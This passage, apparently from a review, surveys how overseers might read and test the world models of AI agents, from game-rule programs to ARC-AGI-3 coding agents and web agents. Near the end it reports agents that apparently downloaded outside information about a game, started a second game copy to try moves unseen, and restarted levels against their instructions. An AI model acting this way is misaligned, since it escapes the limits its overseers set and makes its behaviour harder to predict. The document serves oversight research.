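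A simplified program for tic-tac-toe, with the squares numbered 0 to 8, looks like this:

```python
def get_legal_actions(state):
    if winner(state["board"]):
        return []                 # somebody has won, so no more moves
    return [i for i in range(9) if state["board"][i] is None]

def apply_action(state, square):
    board = list(state["board"])
    board[square] = state["mark"]
    return {"board": board, "mark": "o" if state["mark"] == "x" else "x"}

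def get_rewards(state):
    return {"x": [1, -1], "o": [-1, 1], None: [0, 0]}[winner(state["board"])]
```

Another function, `winner`, checks the eight possible lines and returns "x", "o" or nothing. Someone who knows a little Python can check these rules in a minute. The last function also shows the agent's rewards, which the map of the office did not. The agent gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

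### Tests and repairs

First drafts of the code often contain mistakes, so the system turns every recorded move into a set of tests. Given the recorded position, the program must produce the recorded next position, legal moves and payoffs. The share of tests it passes is its transition accuracy. When a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and rewrites the code. The system keeps several versions of the program and usually repairs one that passes many tests or has had few repairs. It stops when a version passes every test, or after 500 attempts.

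In the five games without hidden information, this took between 2 and 17 calls to Gemini on average. Lehrach and colleagues then checked the programs on 10,000 new transitions, some from random play and some from players using tree search with the true rules. The programs were at least 99.9% accurate in all five games. The programs for gin rummy were much worse, probably because the game's scoring has many steps. After 500 calls, they passed only 78% of their tests and got 75% of new transitions right.

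Games with hidden cards need an extra function because the search has to start from a complete position, which the player doesn't know. The function invents a history of the game, including the deal, that fits what the player has seen. To test the function, the system replays the invented history and checks that the player would have seen the same things. This shows that the history is possible, but not that it is likely. In a poker game with jacks, queens and kings, a function that always dealt the opponent a queen would pass the test whenever a queen was possible.

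A program that Lehrach and colleagues publish for the game Bargaining has a fault of this kind. Two players divide a pool of items, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. Gemini wrote the program without ever seeing the opponent's values, even in the records. Its function for inventing histories assumes that the opponent always values the three kinds of item at 3, 3 and 4. The replay test can't catch this, because the opponent's values never appear in what the player sees. But a reader can see the assumption in a single line of code and can tell from it that an agent using this program will plan as if every opponent had those values.

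### Results against a language model choosing moves directly

The search ran 1,000 simulations before each move. Gemini, as the opponent, received the same rules and five game records and chose its moves by reasoning about them. For the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, the agent's wins in 100 games on each side were:

| Game | Wins when moving first | Wins when moving second | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
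|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100 | 100 | 200 of 200 |
| Generalized chess | 100 | 100 | 189 of 200 |
| Connect Four | 100 | 100 | 3 of 200 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 89 | 93 | 0 of 182 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Quadranto | 91 | 75 | 16 of 166 |
| Hand of War | 35 | 33 | 16 of 68 |

The other games of tic-tac-toe were draws. The only game Gemini won more often was Hand of War, a card game. Lehrach and colleagues invented Hand of War, Quadranto (a hunt on a small grid) and the two generalized games so that none of them could have been in Gemini's training data.

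Players did not get a list of legal moves and forfeited if they failed to make a legal one. The backgammon and chess results therefore mainly show that Gemini struggled to follow the rules. The Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe results are stronger evidence that the search played better.

In the remaining three games, the players earn points. The agent did clearly better than Gemini in Bargaining and about as well or better in a small poker game. It also beat Gemini at gin rummy, but Gemini forfeited at least 99% of those games. The agent lost slightly on average to an opponent moving at random, and it forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules. As in the Atari games, a good result against one opponent is weak evidence of an accurate world model.

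Code that runs can still be far from correct. For *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, write 175 programs for seven games without any repairs. The programs passed 98.4% of basic checks, such as whether all the functions were present, but only 33.8% of the tests of the game's rules and 14.0% of those on hidden information. Another language model wrote the rule tests, and some of these may be wrong too. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) report in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* that their checks accepted every program from a small language model, although none had all the rules right.

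### Passing every test and still losing

Repairing the programs against recorded games is meant to catch such errors. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) examined whether it always does by building programs in much the same way, mostly with the GPT-5.4 family of models, and testing them on about 40 random games.

For small games with complete rules, every program that passed the tests was also right, or almost always right, in the positions that a tree search visits. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions. The program's only error was to list legal moves after the game had ended, as the example above would do without its first two lines. This didn't affect the search, which never looks up moves in a finished game.

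A harmful error has to affect situations that random players rarely reach but good players often do. Such errors are hard to construct. In Connect Four, every added rule that strongly affected play also decided at least 12% of random games, so 40 test games would nearly always have revealed it. A better candidate was the generalized chess game from Lehrach and colleagues, played on a 5×5 board, where a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Random players usually make blunders that end the game quickly. Players using tree search last longer, and reached the 100-move limit in 28% to 43% of games, depending on the measurement.

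Aguilar Martín therefore added a rule that if both generals survive to the limit, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. A program without it treats every such game as a draw, but can still score 100% on transition accuracy if no test game triggers the rule. The program is also right in over 98% of the positions the search visits, so its average accuracy on those positions would barely reflect the error.

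To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that lacked only this rule and played it against a search with the true rules. It scored 40.4% over 2,400 games, counting each draw as half a win. A program with the complete rules scored 49.5% against the same opponent. The difference of 0.091 is the *play cost* of the missing rule, with a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117.

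Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed all their tests, and in each case the test games contained no example of the missing rule. These nine won 34.5% of their games, a play cost of 0.154, perhaps because they contained other small errors. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1% of their games.

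### How the harm depends on the number of test games

The expected harm from a missing rule follows from two quantities. Let r be the rule's *rarity*, the probability that one random game triggers it. One test game then misses the rule with probability 1 − r. If the games are independent, all N of them miss it with probability

(1 − r) × (1 − r) × … × (1 − r) = (1 − r)^N

Only then does the faulty program pass and go into use, where it loses the play cost. So

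expected harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%, this gives:

| Random test games, N | Chance that all of them miss the rule | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 0.071 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 50 | 28% | 0.026 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

The expected harm of 0.026 is an average over all faulty programs. The tests stop most of them, but 28% pass and lose 9.1 percentage points each. An overseer can't tell from its score whether a program that passed is faulty.

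At this rarity, it takes 182 games to bring the chance of a miss below 1%, and that many are easy to run. But if the rule were ten times rarer, the chance of missing it in 200 games would still be 61%. The overseer also can't work out how many games are enough, because that depends on how rare the missing rule is, and nobody has noticed that it is missing.

The first factor in the law is exact for independent random games, but the play cost has to be measured in experiments. Aguilar Martín treats the play cost as roughly constant as the rule becomes rarer, and there is some support for this. Raising the move limit from 30 to 100 cut the share of random games that reached the limit from 44% to 7%, while the share for tree-search players stayed between 18% and 28%. An agent with the faulty program plays exactly like one with the true rules until its search reaches a position where the missing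 rule matters, so the play cost can't exceed the probability that this happens during a game.

The law describes testing with random games, so the obvious remedy is to test with skillfully played games as well. Lehrach and colleagues did this in their final check, but not in the tests that decided when to stop repairing a program. Testing with skilled play requires a correct copy of the game to play on, or at least records of skilled games.

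### Why further examples did not restore the rule

If the test games contain no example of a rule, programs with and without it give identical answers on every test. No learner can then tell from the games which program is right. A learner would have to know the rule already or get it from the written description.

Surprisingly, examples didn't help either. Aguilar Martín collected 54 real transitions in which the rule applied and gave the models up to 12 rounds of repair. Accuracy stalled at 95.9%, and neither the smaller nor the larger GPT-5.4 model wrote the rule. Adding 120 invented examples reduced the larger model's accuracy to 0.4%, because some of the positions could never occur in a real game and the model broke correct parts of the program in trying to fit them. When the written rules included the missing sentence, the smaller model got everything right on its first attempt.

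Using more random games did not help. Every program from 120 runs lacked the rule, even with up to 200 games in the first batch and fresh games for each repair. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had been cut short and never showed the correct payoffs, so the models had been given almost none of the evidence. After this was fixed, the messages showed that the correct payoffs were 1 and −1 where the program gave 0 and 0, but all 12 new programs still lacked the rule. Nine of them were otherwise correct and stuck at about 99.9% accuracy.

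The models seem to have treated the written rules as authoritative and used the examples to check their code. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet considered the mismatched positions and concluded that scoring them as draws "already matched the specification". Aguilar Martín calls this translating rules rather than inferring them. This result may not last, since the main experiments used one family of models, with only a few trials of two others, and stronger models or a different set-up could do better.

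The failures that remain at 99.9% accuracy are useful to an overseer because they follow a pattern. In those nine programs, every failure occurs at the move limit when one side has more pieces. An overseer who read the failures, instead of accepting 99.9% as good enough, could probably guess the rule and add it to the description.

### Testing what the players know

A program can also have the right moves and payoffs but be wrong about what the players can see. A transition test can't detect this error because it compares complete positions before and after a move, which don't depend on what the players see.

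Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the description included this rule, the program was right about everything. Without it, transition accuracy was still 100%, but the program was right only 2% of the time about what a player sees and 18% of the time about which positions are possible.

A separate test of these functions helps, but it has the same weakness as before if it uses random games. To show this, Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must make eight safe moves to survive. The safe move depends on the player's type, so a single move reveals the type. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type. Players who know the rules always reach the final round, but two random players reach it only once in 65,536 games.

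Aguilar Martín then wrote a program by hand that infers the opponent's type correctly in every round except the last, where it gets the type backwards. The program passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games. It then lost all 1,200 real games against a correct program, whereas two correct programs always draw. Replacing one of the random test games with a game between competent players exposed the error. Beacon is an artificial game built to make the point, and nobody has shown how often errors like this arise naturally.

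### Forecasting with a faulty program

An overseer who has the agent's program can run the same search to predict its move. As with the office robot's outdated map, this works even if the program is wrong. Suppose the agent in the chess game is one piece behind near the move limit. It can attack, with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, or play safe until the limit. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, attacking is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The faulty program scores playing safe as a draw, worth 0, so the agent plays safe. Under the true rules, it then loses on pieces, so attacking would have been better. The overseer can predict the move correctly and still wrongly expect a draw.

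Reading the code helps with this error only if the reader knows what to look for. Readers can see and question the assumption about values in the Bargaining code, but nothing in the chess code shows that a rule is missing, and a program that calls a draw after 100 moves looks sensible. Comparing the code with the written rules doesn't help either if both omit the rule.

Parts of the search are random, so an overseer running it without the agent's random numbers gets only probabilities when two moves are close. The opponent's reply can also take the game off the predicted line after one move. None of these studies measured how well a person or another program could forecast the agent's moves from its code.

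### Readable rules do not make a readable search

Even with correct rules, a person can know which move the search picks without understanding why. The rules of tic-tac-toe fit on half a page, but the search of Lehrach and colleagues runs 1,000 simulations before each move. In most games, it judges each new position by playing ten random games from it. This can add up to 10,000 games for a single move, and the choice depends on an average over all of them. In two games, the search instead judges unfinished positions with a formula that Gemini wrote. A person can read the formula, which in Bargaining starts from the assumption that a fair share is half the total value, but the choice still depends on how hundreds of such estimates combine.

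Every node in this search tree is an exact position that anyone can set up on a board, which is an advantage over MuZero's tree. But there are too many nodes to examine individually, and a reader can't tell from their visit counts and averages why the search rejected a particular alternative.

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Llama 3.3, answer questions about the recorded search of an agent that had to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. If the search had barely explored the move in question, the system could run more simulations from that point before answering. Of 21 answers, 15 mentioned all the evidence the researchers were looking for.

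That is a lenient test, as the paper's example shows. According to the answer, the agent went left because left had the best average value, −0.733 against −0.761 and −0.789 for two alternatives. The answer gives the risk of going down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another, and omits the fourth direction. The researchers call their results preliminary and have not yet tested whether such explanations help people.

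Some agents with readable rules don't search, so they have no plan to explain. Lehrach and colleagues also trained neural networks to play by practising inside the programs for 10 million steps. These networks choose moves directly, as does the policy trained inside PoE-World's rules.

When the agent uses search, an overseer may do better to query the search tree with code than to read it. Because each node is an exact position, a short program could count how many lines below the favoured move lose the general, or list every line in which the agent gives up a piece. The results are only as accurate as the rules that generated the tree. If the tree were built without the piece-count rule, no line would end with the agent losing at the move limit, however many positions the overseer searched.

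## Coding agents that write and revise their world model while they play

Lehrach and colleagues gave their language model a description of each game's rules, but other agents have to discover the rules by playing. These agents write a program that predicts the game, check it against everything they have seen, and rewrite it when it is wrong. An overseer can read the program at any time, and it often contains the agent's current guess about the goal. In most of these systems, however, a language model decides when to consult the program and whether to follow its recommendations. In the one study that measured how often agents followed them, agents took exactly the recommended action 51% to 98% of the time, depending on the language model and the set-up.

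### An outline in symbols, the details in Python

TheoryCoder, a game-playing agent from 2025, keeps two world models of the same game. One is an outline in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a notation from 1998 that many standard planning programs accept. The other is a Python function that predicts the result of each button press. The outline consists of *operators*, which are abstract actions with a name, preconditions (what must hold beforehand) and effects (what changes). In a grid world with keys and doors, an operator for unlocking might look like this:

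```lisp
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?d ?k)
  :precondition (and (locked ?d) (holding ?k) (fits ?k ?d))
  :effect (not (locked ?d)))
```

Here ?d stands for any door and ?k for any key. If the door is locked and the agent holds a key that fits, it can unlock the door. Suppose there are two similar operators, one for picking up a key and one for entering a room, which requires an unlocked door. For an agent that has to get into a room behind a red door, the planner returns three steps:

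1. pickup red_key
2. unlock red_door red_key
3. enter red_room red_door

A second planner then uses the Python model to search for button presses that achieve each step, such as "forward, forward, left, pickup" for the first step. Small Python functions check whether the resulting state has the effect listed in the operator.

Someone who saw only those four presses would know that the agent was about to pick up a key. The outline also shows what the key is for, and that taking it away would stop the plan if no other key fits. An overseer who wants the red door to stay locked can find the step that unlocks it before the agent moves. With only the button presses, the overseer would have to simulate the whole run, because the "toggle" button both opens ordinary closed doors and unlocks locked ones.

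The outline doesn't contain the route, though. A vase between the agent and the key wouldn't appear in any of the three operators, and the second planner looks only for the shortest sequence of presses. To find out whether the agent will hit the vase, the overseer has to run the Python model too, and that model has to include the vase.

In the original TheoryCoder, a person wrote the operators. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) presents TheoryCoder-2, in which GPT-4o writes them after seeing a few toy examples. In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds, the agent learned to pick up keys and unlock doors on two easy levels, then had to combine these skills on three harder ones. It solved two of the three, more than any competing agent, and used about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each, compared with 33,000 on the level where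 it learned to unlock doors.

The Python model that Ahmed and colleagues publish for BabyAI has a mistake that a reader can spot. According to the game's description, the agent can't stand on another object, but the code checks only for walls and closed or locked doors, so in the model the agent can walk over a key. The words in the outline can also mislead, because they mean only what the checking functions compute. With one way of naming the doors, GPT-4o wrote functions that wrongly assumed an open door would disappear from the list of objects. Operators can also be coarse. In a dungeon game, TheoryCoder-2 learned a single "attack" operator that covers picking up a wand, aiming it and firing.

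Still, TheoryCoder has an advantage for an overseer that most later agents lack. A language model writes its files, but ordinary search algorithms choose its button presses, apart from some exploration. An overseer with the same files could run the same searches and get the same plan, whether or not the plan would work, until the agent next revised its model.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general reasoning. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of possible actions, but isn't told the goal or what the actions do. The games have no randomness. Each game has several levels, and later levels usually add something new. ARC Prize has published 25 games with 183 levels and keeps others back for testing.

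The score rewards players who need few actions. If a typical first-time human player completes a level in h actions and the agent needs a actions, the agent gets

100 × (h / a)²

points, up to a limit of 115. An agent that takes 40 actions where the human took 20 gets only 25 points. An unfinished level scores 0, later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

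Because real actions cost points and imagined ones are free, it can pay to build a model first. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that does this. It uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read, edit and run files. A simple outer program starts the game and prompts Codex to work through a loop:

1. Write: Codex fills in Python templates for the game's rules, for drawing the expected screen, and for a planner.
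2. Check: a verifier replays the recorded actions in the program and compares the predicted screens with the real ones.
3. Simplify: Codex replaces special cases with general rules. Many programs can fit a few observations, and a simpler one is more likely to hold on the next level.
4. Plan: the planner searches the program for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
5. Act: a "plan executor" carries out the sequence in the real game, one action at a time, and stops as soon as a real screen differs from the predicted one.

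The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1 with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and a score of 41.3 with the older GPT-5.4. Results on individual games varied a lot, and in one the older model scored 100 and the newer one 57.8. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong program and then keeps refining it. The replay check can't rule this out because it covers only past moves.

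The plan executor would be valuable to an overseer because it lists a whole sequence of actions in advance, with the expected screen after each one, and flags the first screen that doesn't match. But Codex can also send actions directly to the game, since the prompt's instruction to use the executor isn't enforced.

### Which parts of the loop are necessary?

In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a streamlined agent. The simplest only has to keep notes on the game in plain language. The second must also maintain a program and a planner, the third also gets prompts to simplify them, and the fourth adds fixed templates and the replay check. All four can run Python whenever they like, so the notes-only version may still write throwaway scripts. Each version played each public game once with each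 setting:

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program added | Simplification added | Templates and replay check added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The choice of language model and effort mattered more than most of the differences between versions. Requiring the agent to maintain a program clearly helped in only one of the four settings. Simplification helped in three and hurt the weakest agent, perhaps because constant rewriting disrupts a model that is still being developed. The full version performed best in every setting, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the notes-only version, and the templates may have contributed as much to its lead as the replay check did.

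Individual runs could still go badly wrong. On one game, the full version scored 4.8, while the notes-only agent scored 90.6 with the same model and effort. In a batch that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, it spent 1,008 actions on a level that takes a person 61 actions.

With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even the notes-only version came close to a perfect score. At maximum effort, it scored 96.0 and the full version scored 98.8. Both completed all 183 levels with far fewer actions than the human total of 17,135. The full version used more than three times as much computation, so a developer who cares only about the score might not choose it for 2.8 more points.

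An overseer might benefit from the full version, which provides both the notes and the program. The notes are easier to read, and the agent is prompted to include its current objective and the observations it can't yet explain, which a transition function doesn't contain. But an overseer can run the program to see what it predicts and replay 200 recorded actions to check whether it is right, which isn't possible with the notes.

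### Keeping track of what the agent doesn't know

OPINE-World, an agent from the University of Toronto, combines notes and a program with a third record, which shows where the agent is unsure. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, have it count how often each effect follows when the agent performs a given action on a given type of object. If an effect has occurred k times in n tries and there are m possible effects, the agent estimates its probability as

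q = (k + 1) / (n + m)

It then works out the entropy of these probabilities, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all effects look equally likely.

Suppose the agent has clicked on coloured squares six times. Three times only the clicked square changed colour, and three times its neighbours changed too. Each outcome has an estimated probability of (3 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.5, so the uncertainty is 1. Since the game involves no chance, mixed results mean that the agent is overlooking some difference between the squares. If it notices that some squares have a mark and counts those separately, each group has three identical results. The probabilities in each group become 0.8 and 0.2, the uncertainty falls to 0.72, and further clicks with the same result would lower it more.

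Using Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4. Without the counts, it completed 12 and scored 58.2, often because it never tried what it needed to discover. In tests on one game, the plain-language notes also reduced the actions and computation needed early on. Courtis and colleagues explain that the notes can include several competing explanations, while the program can implement only one.

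For the same reason, an overseer who read only the program would miss the alternatives that the agent may test next. The counts help by showing which objects the agent is likely to experiment with. Unlike the chess program with the missing rule, they also give some warning of gaps in the model. The warning covers only objects the agent has already dealt with, and Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that a program that fits the record may be wrong about any others.

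### Can an overseer read the best players' models?

Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, report a perfect score of 100 on the public games with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 needed 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the human total. In their system, also called Tycho, one copy of the language model plays the game and can have another copy, the "builder", write or repair a Python program. The program must set up the starting state, predict the effect of each action, draw the resulting screen, and recognise when a level is won or lost. It can leave parts of the screen blank where it has no prediction.

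Frontier models with less support have caught up on games that ARC Prize does not release. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 in two versions of the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The versions differ in the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). In the standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

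| System | Language model | Games | Score | What carries over between moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 100 | program, notes and full record |
| Rodionov's full version | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 98.8–99.0 | program, notes and full record |
| Rodionov's notes-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 92.3–96.0 | notes and full record |
| OPINE-World | Opus 4.8 | public | 78.4 | program, notes, counts and full record |
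| Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | held back | 62.7 | notes |
| OpenAI-specific harness | GPT-6 Astra | held back | 99.9 | hidden reasoning |

The public games are easier than the unseen ones, and the newer models may have encountered them in training, so results on the two sets aren't directly comparable. Still, the table shows that a system can keep a readable program and get a perfect score on the public games. The best result on unseen games came from a system whose memory outsiders can't read. That doesn't show that hidden memory works better than readable memory, because the standard harness makes the model discard most of its reasoning, and a harness that kept the same reasoning in readable form might do just as well.

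ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra also built compact symbolic models of the games, with logical rules written in its own shorthand. So a strong model may build something like a PDDL outline without being asked. An overseer who saw the outline would first have to learn the shorthand, and would have no program to test the outline with.

### How often agents take their program's advice

With Opus 4.8, Lehmann and colleagues compared four set-ups. In one, the agent had no program. In the others, the playing model wrote the program itself, asked the builder for it, or got an automatic repair from the builder whenever a check failed. They recorded how often the program predicted the next screen correctly before the agent moved. They also recorded every recommended action and whether the agent took it in the same turn, down to the exact square for a click:

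| Who maintains the program | Score | Screens predicted correctly | Recommendations | Followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program (Opus 4.8) | 79.1 | – | – | – |
| The player (Opus 4.8) | 85.4 | 14% | 29 | 86% |
| Builder, on request (Opus 4.8) | 88.5 | 16% | 68 | 51% |
| Builder, automatically (Opus 4.8) | 83.1 | 88% | 970 | 57% |
| Builder, on request (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100 | – | 644 | 98% |
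| Builder, on request (Opus 5) | 100 | – | 129 | 84% |

The most accurate program didn't produce the best score, so accuracy alone wasn't enough, though with only one run of each set-up, the order of the three versions with a program may be luck. A screen counts as wrong if even one of its 4,096 cells is wrong, so a program that gets a low percentage of screens right could still be useful. The agent without a program scored about as well as OPINE-World did with the same language model at a lower reasoning effort. Much of OPINE-World's improvement over the 1.5 that Opus 4.8 scores by itself may therefore come from having tools and a complete record of the game.

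The last two columns matter most to an overseer. When Opus 4.8 asked the builder for help, it took exactly the recommended action only about half the time. Its programs had low accuracy overall, but it followed the advice hardly more often when they were 88% accurate. About half of its departures from the advice were clicks on a different square. A forecast that is exactly right half the time is still useful when a click could land on any of 4,096 cells, but an overseer couldn't rely on it to rule out any action. The newer models followed advice much more often, and their programs were also better. By the end of the run, GPT-5.6 Sol's program reproduced 182 of the 183 levels exactly.

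These percentages are only a rough measure of whether agents follow their written model. A recommendation is the builder's advice, which may not come from running the program. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the player sees the same evidence as the builder and could have reached the same decision without the advice. Recommendations preceded less than 1% of Opus 4.8's actions when it asked for help, and about 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but some recommendations started long plans. In one level, Opus 4.8 accepted the first action of a 13-step plan that the program had found, then carried out the other 12 without a mistake. Nobody has counted how many of all an agent's actions match what its program would have recommended.

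Often there was no working program to consult. With automatic repairs, one was available before only 52% of actions, compared with 84% and 89% in the other two set-ups. The programs were also bad at predicting the events an overseer would most want to know about. In the three set-ups with Opus 4.8, the agent lost a level 22 times while it had a working program, and the program predicted none of these losses.

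A program can also simulate a game accurately but have the wrong goal. In one game, the builder wrote an accurate simulator of a gripper that moves blocks, but neither copy of the model knew what counted as winning. They guessed at the goal from symbols on the screen, then found long plans to reach each guessed goal and carried them out. After 13 calls to the builder and 314 actions, the agent hadn't completed any level. An overseer with the program and the current guess might have predicted many of those actions, but would have been wrong to expect any of them to win the level.

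### Actions that the program doesn't cover

A program that models a game covers only moves in the game, but a coding agent can also run commands on its computer. In early versions of Rodionov's test set-up, one agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material about the game it was playing. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without losing points. Rodionov found only one clear case of outside information, discarded the results from those versions and closed the gaps. An overseer who had read the agent's world model perfectly would have had no warning, because the model doesn't include web searches or second copies of the game.

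After the repairs, the agent still departed from its instructions in smaller ways. Rodionov reports that in the July study it occasionally restarted a level by itself, although the prompts prohibited this. It also sometimes went on to the next level when it should have handed back control. These incidents were harmless, but they show that an instruction to use the program, or to stay within it, is weak evidence that the agent will do so.

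Ordinary software can enforce such rules. For the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Rodionov changed the game connection so that, once a level is lost, it rejects every action except a restart. An overseer could go further and accept an action only if it is the next step of a plan the program has found, which would make these agents about as predictable as TheoryCoder.

However, an agent in an unfamiliar game has to try things its program can't yet predict. Sometimes one action can both advance a plan and test an idea. In one of Tycho's games, GPT-5.6 Sol had assumed that all pistons extend downwards, and an exhaustive search of its program found no way to win. It revised the program so that pistons extend away from the surface they are attached to, and the first step of the new plan also tested this revision. But early in a game there may be no plan, so the overseer would have to allow some experiments,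 perhaps only those for which the agent first records what it expects to happen. An agent like GPT-5.6 Sol, which already took 98% of the recommendations it received, might lose little under such a rule. Opus 4.8 would probably lose more, since its programs were usually wrong when it chose to maintain them.

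## Language-model agents that predict the results of an action before taking it

Agents that use websites, phones and office software often have a world model that is simpler than a program. Before acting, they prompt a language model to describe in ordinary sentences what the action will do. An overseer can read this prediction before the agent acts, and guards that use such predictions stop some harmful actions. But agents often ignore or misuse the predictions, and the guards raise many false alarms. One guard for phone agents caught 79% of unsafe runs but also flagged 40% of safe ones.

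### One cycle, with an order form

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one ink cartridge. The order form has a box for monthly delivery, which the shop has already ticked. The agent proposes three actions. A language model predicts the result of each, and a language model (often the same one) scores how well that result serves the request:

| Possible action | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
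| Click "Place order" | The shop charges £18, confirms the order and starts a monthly delivery. | 0.4 |
| Untick "Deliver monthly" | The box clears. Nothing has been bought yet. | 0.8 |
| Click "Continue shopping" | The front page opens. The cartridge stays in the basket. | 0.1 |

The agent unticks the box, reads the new page and starts again. The predictions are its world model, and the scores reflect its goal. Before any money moves, an overseer can see that "Place order" would start a subscription, but only because the prediction mentions it. If the model had left out the monthly delivery, "Place order" would probably have scored highest, and the overseer would have had no warning.

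This way of choosing actions on websites goes back largely to WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2024. Li and colleagues report in their survey that WebDreamer's short descriptions of what would change worked about as well as predictions of the page's code when the agent looked only a little way ahead, but deteriorated fastest as it looked further.

Newer systems vary how far ahead they predict and which predictions they trust. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how many steps to imagine, from none up to a limit. The agent then reviews the imagined steps for problems before choosing a real action. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, it succeeded on 36% of simulated household tasks, compared with 17% for an agent that only reasons and acts. The agent needed no extra training, but its world model had learned from recorded runs.

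WorldEvolver, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, hides predictions that the world model is unsure of. Its measure of confidence is

q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to one token of its prediction. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give q = 0.69, so with a threshold of 0.7 the agent would never see that prediction. This measures confidence in the wording, and a model can be confident and wrong.

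WorldEvolver predicts the result of the agent's draft action. If the agent then chooses a different action, the system predicts that action's result too, but the agent doesn't see this second prediction before acting. The system uses it only to learn, by comparing it with what happens. An overseer reading the log would need the second prediction, because the first describes an action the agent no longer plans to take.

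### Agents that ignore or misread a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found that agents do badly even with correct predictions. They gave nine vision-language models four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling into a hole, finding a place in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. Before making a real move, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment.

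| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

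Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, and forcing models to use it lowered average success further. GPT-5 was a partial exception. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the grid and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but its overall success rate barely changed.

Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused the predicted results about 15% of the time. Some kept simulating and replanning without making a move that helped. Others misread the result or tested only their first guess. Runs with more simulator calls were less successful, although harder tasks may have prompted more calls. GPT-4o classified the causes, so the breakdown is rough.

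They also tested the models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine models used it in fewer than 1% of cases. When models did use it, they often described the scene too vaguely and got back an ambiguous video that left them more confused.

These models are old by now, but newer ones also leave predictions unused. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, offered four models an optional tool that predicts the risks of an action. The models used it in 25% to 47% of office-style digital tasks and in 0% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 16% of household tasks. An overseer who read only the predictions an agent requested would therefore have none for most tasks, and would do better to request one for every action.

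### How quickly the predictions go wrong

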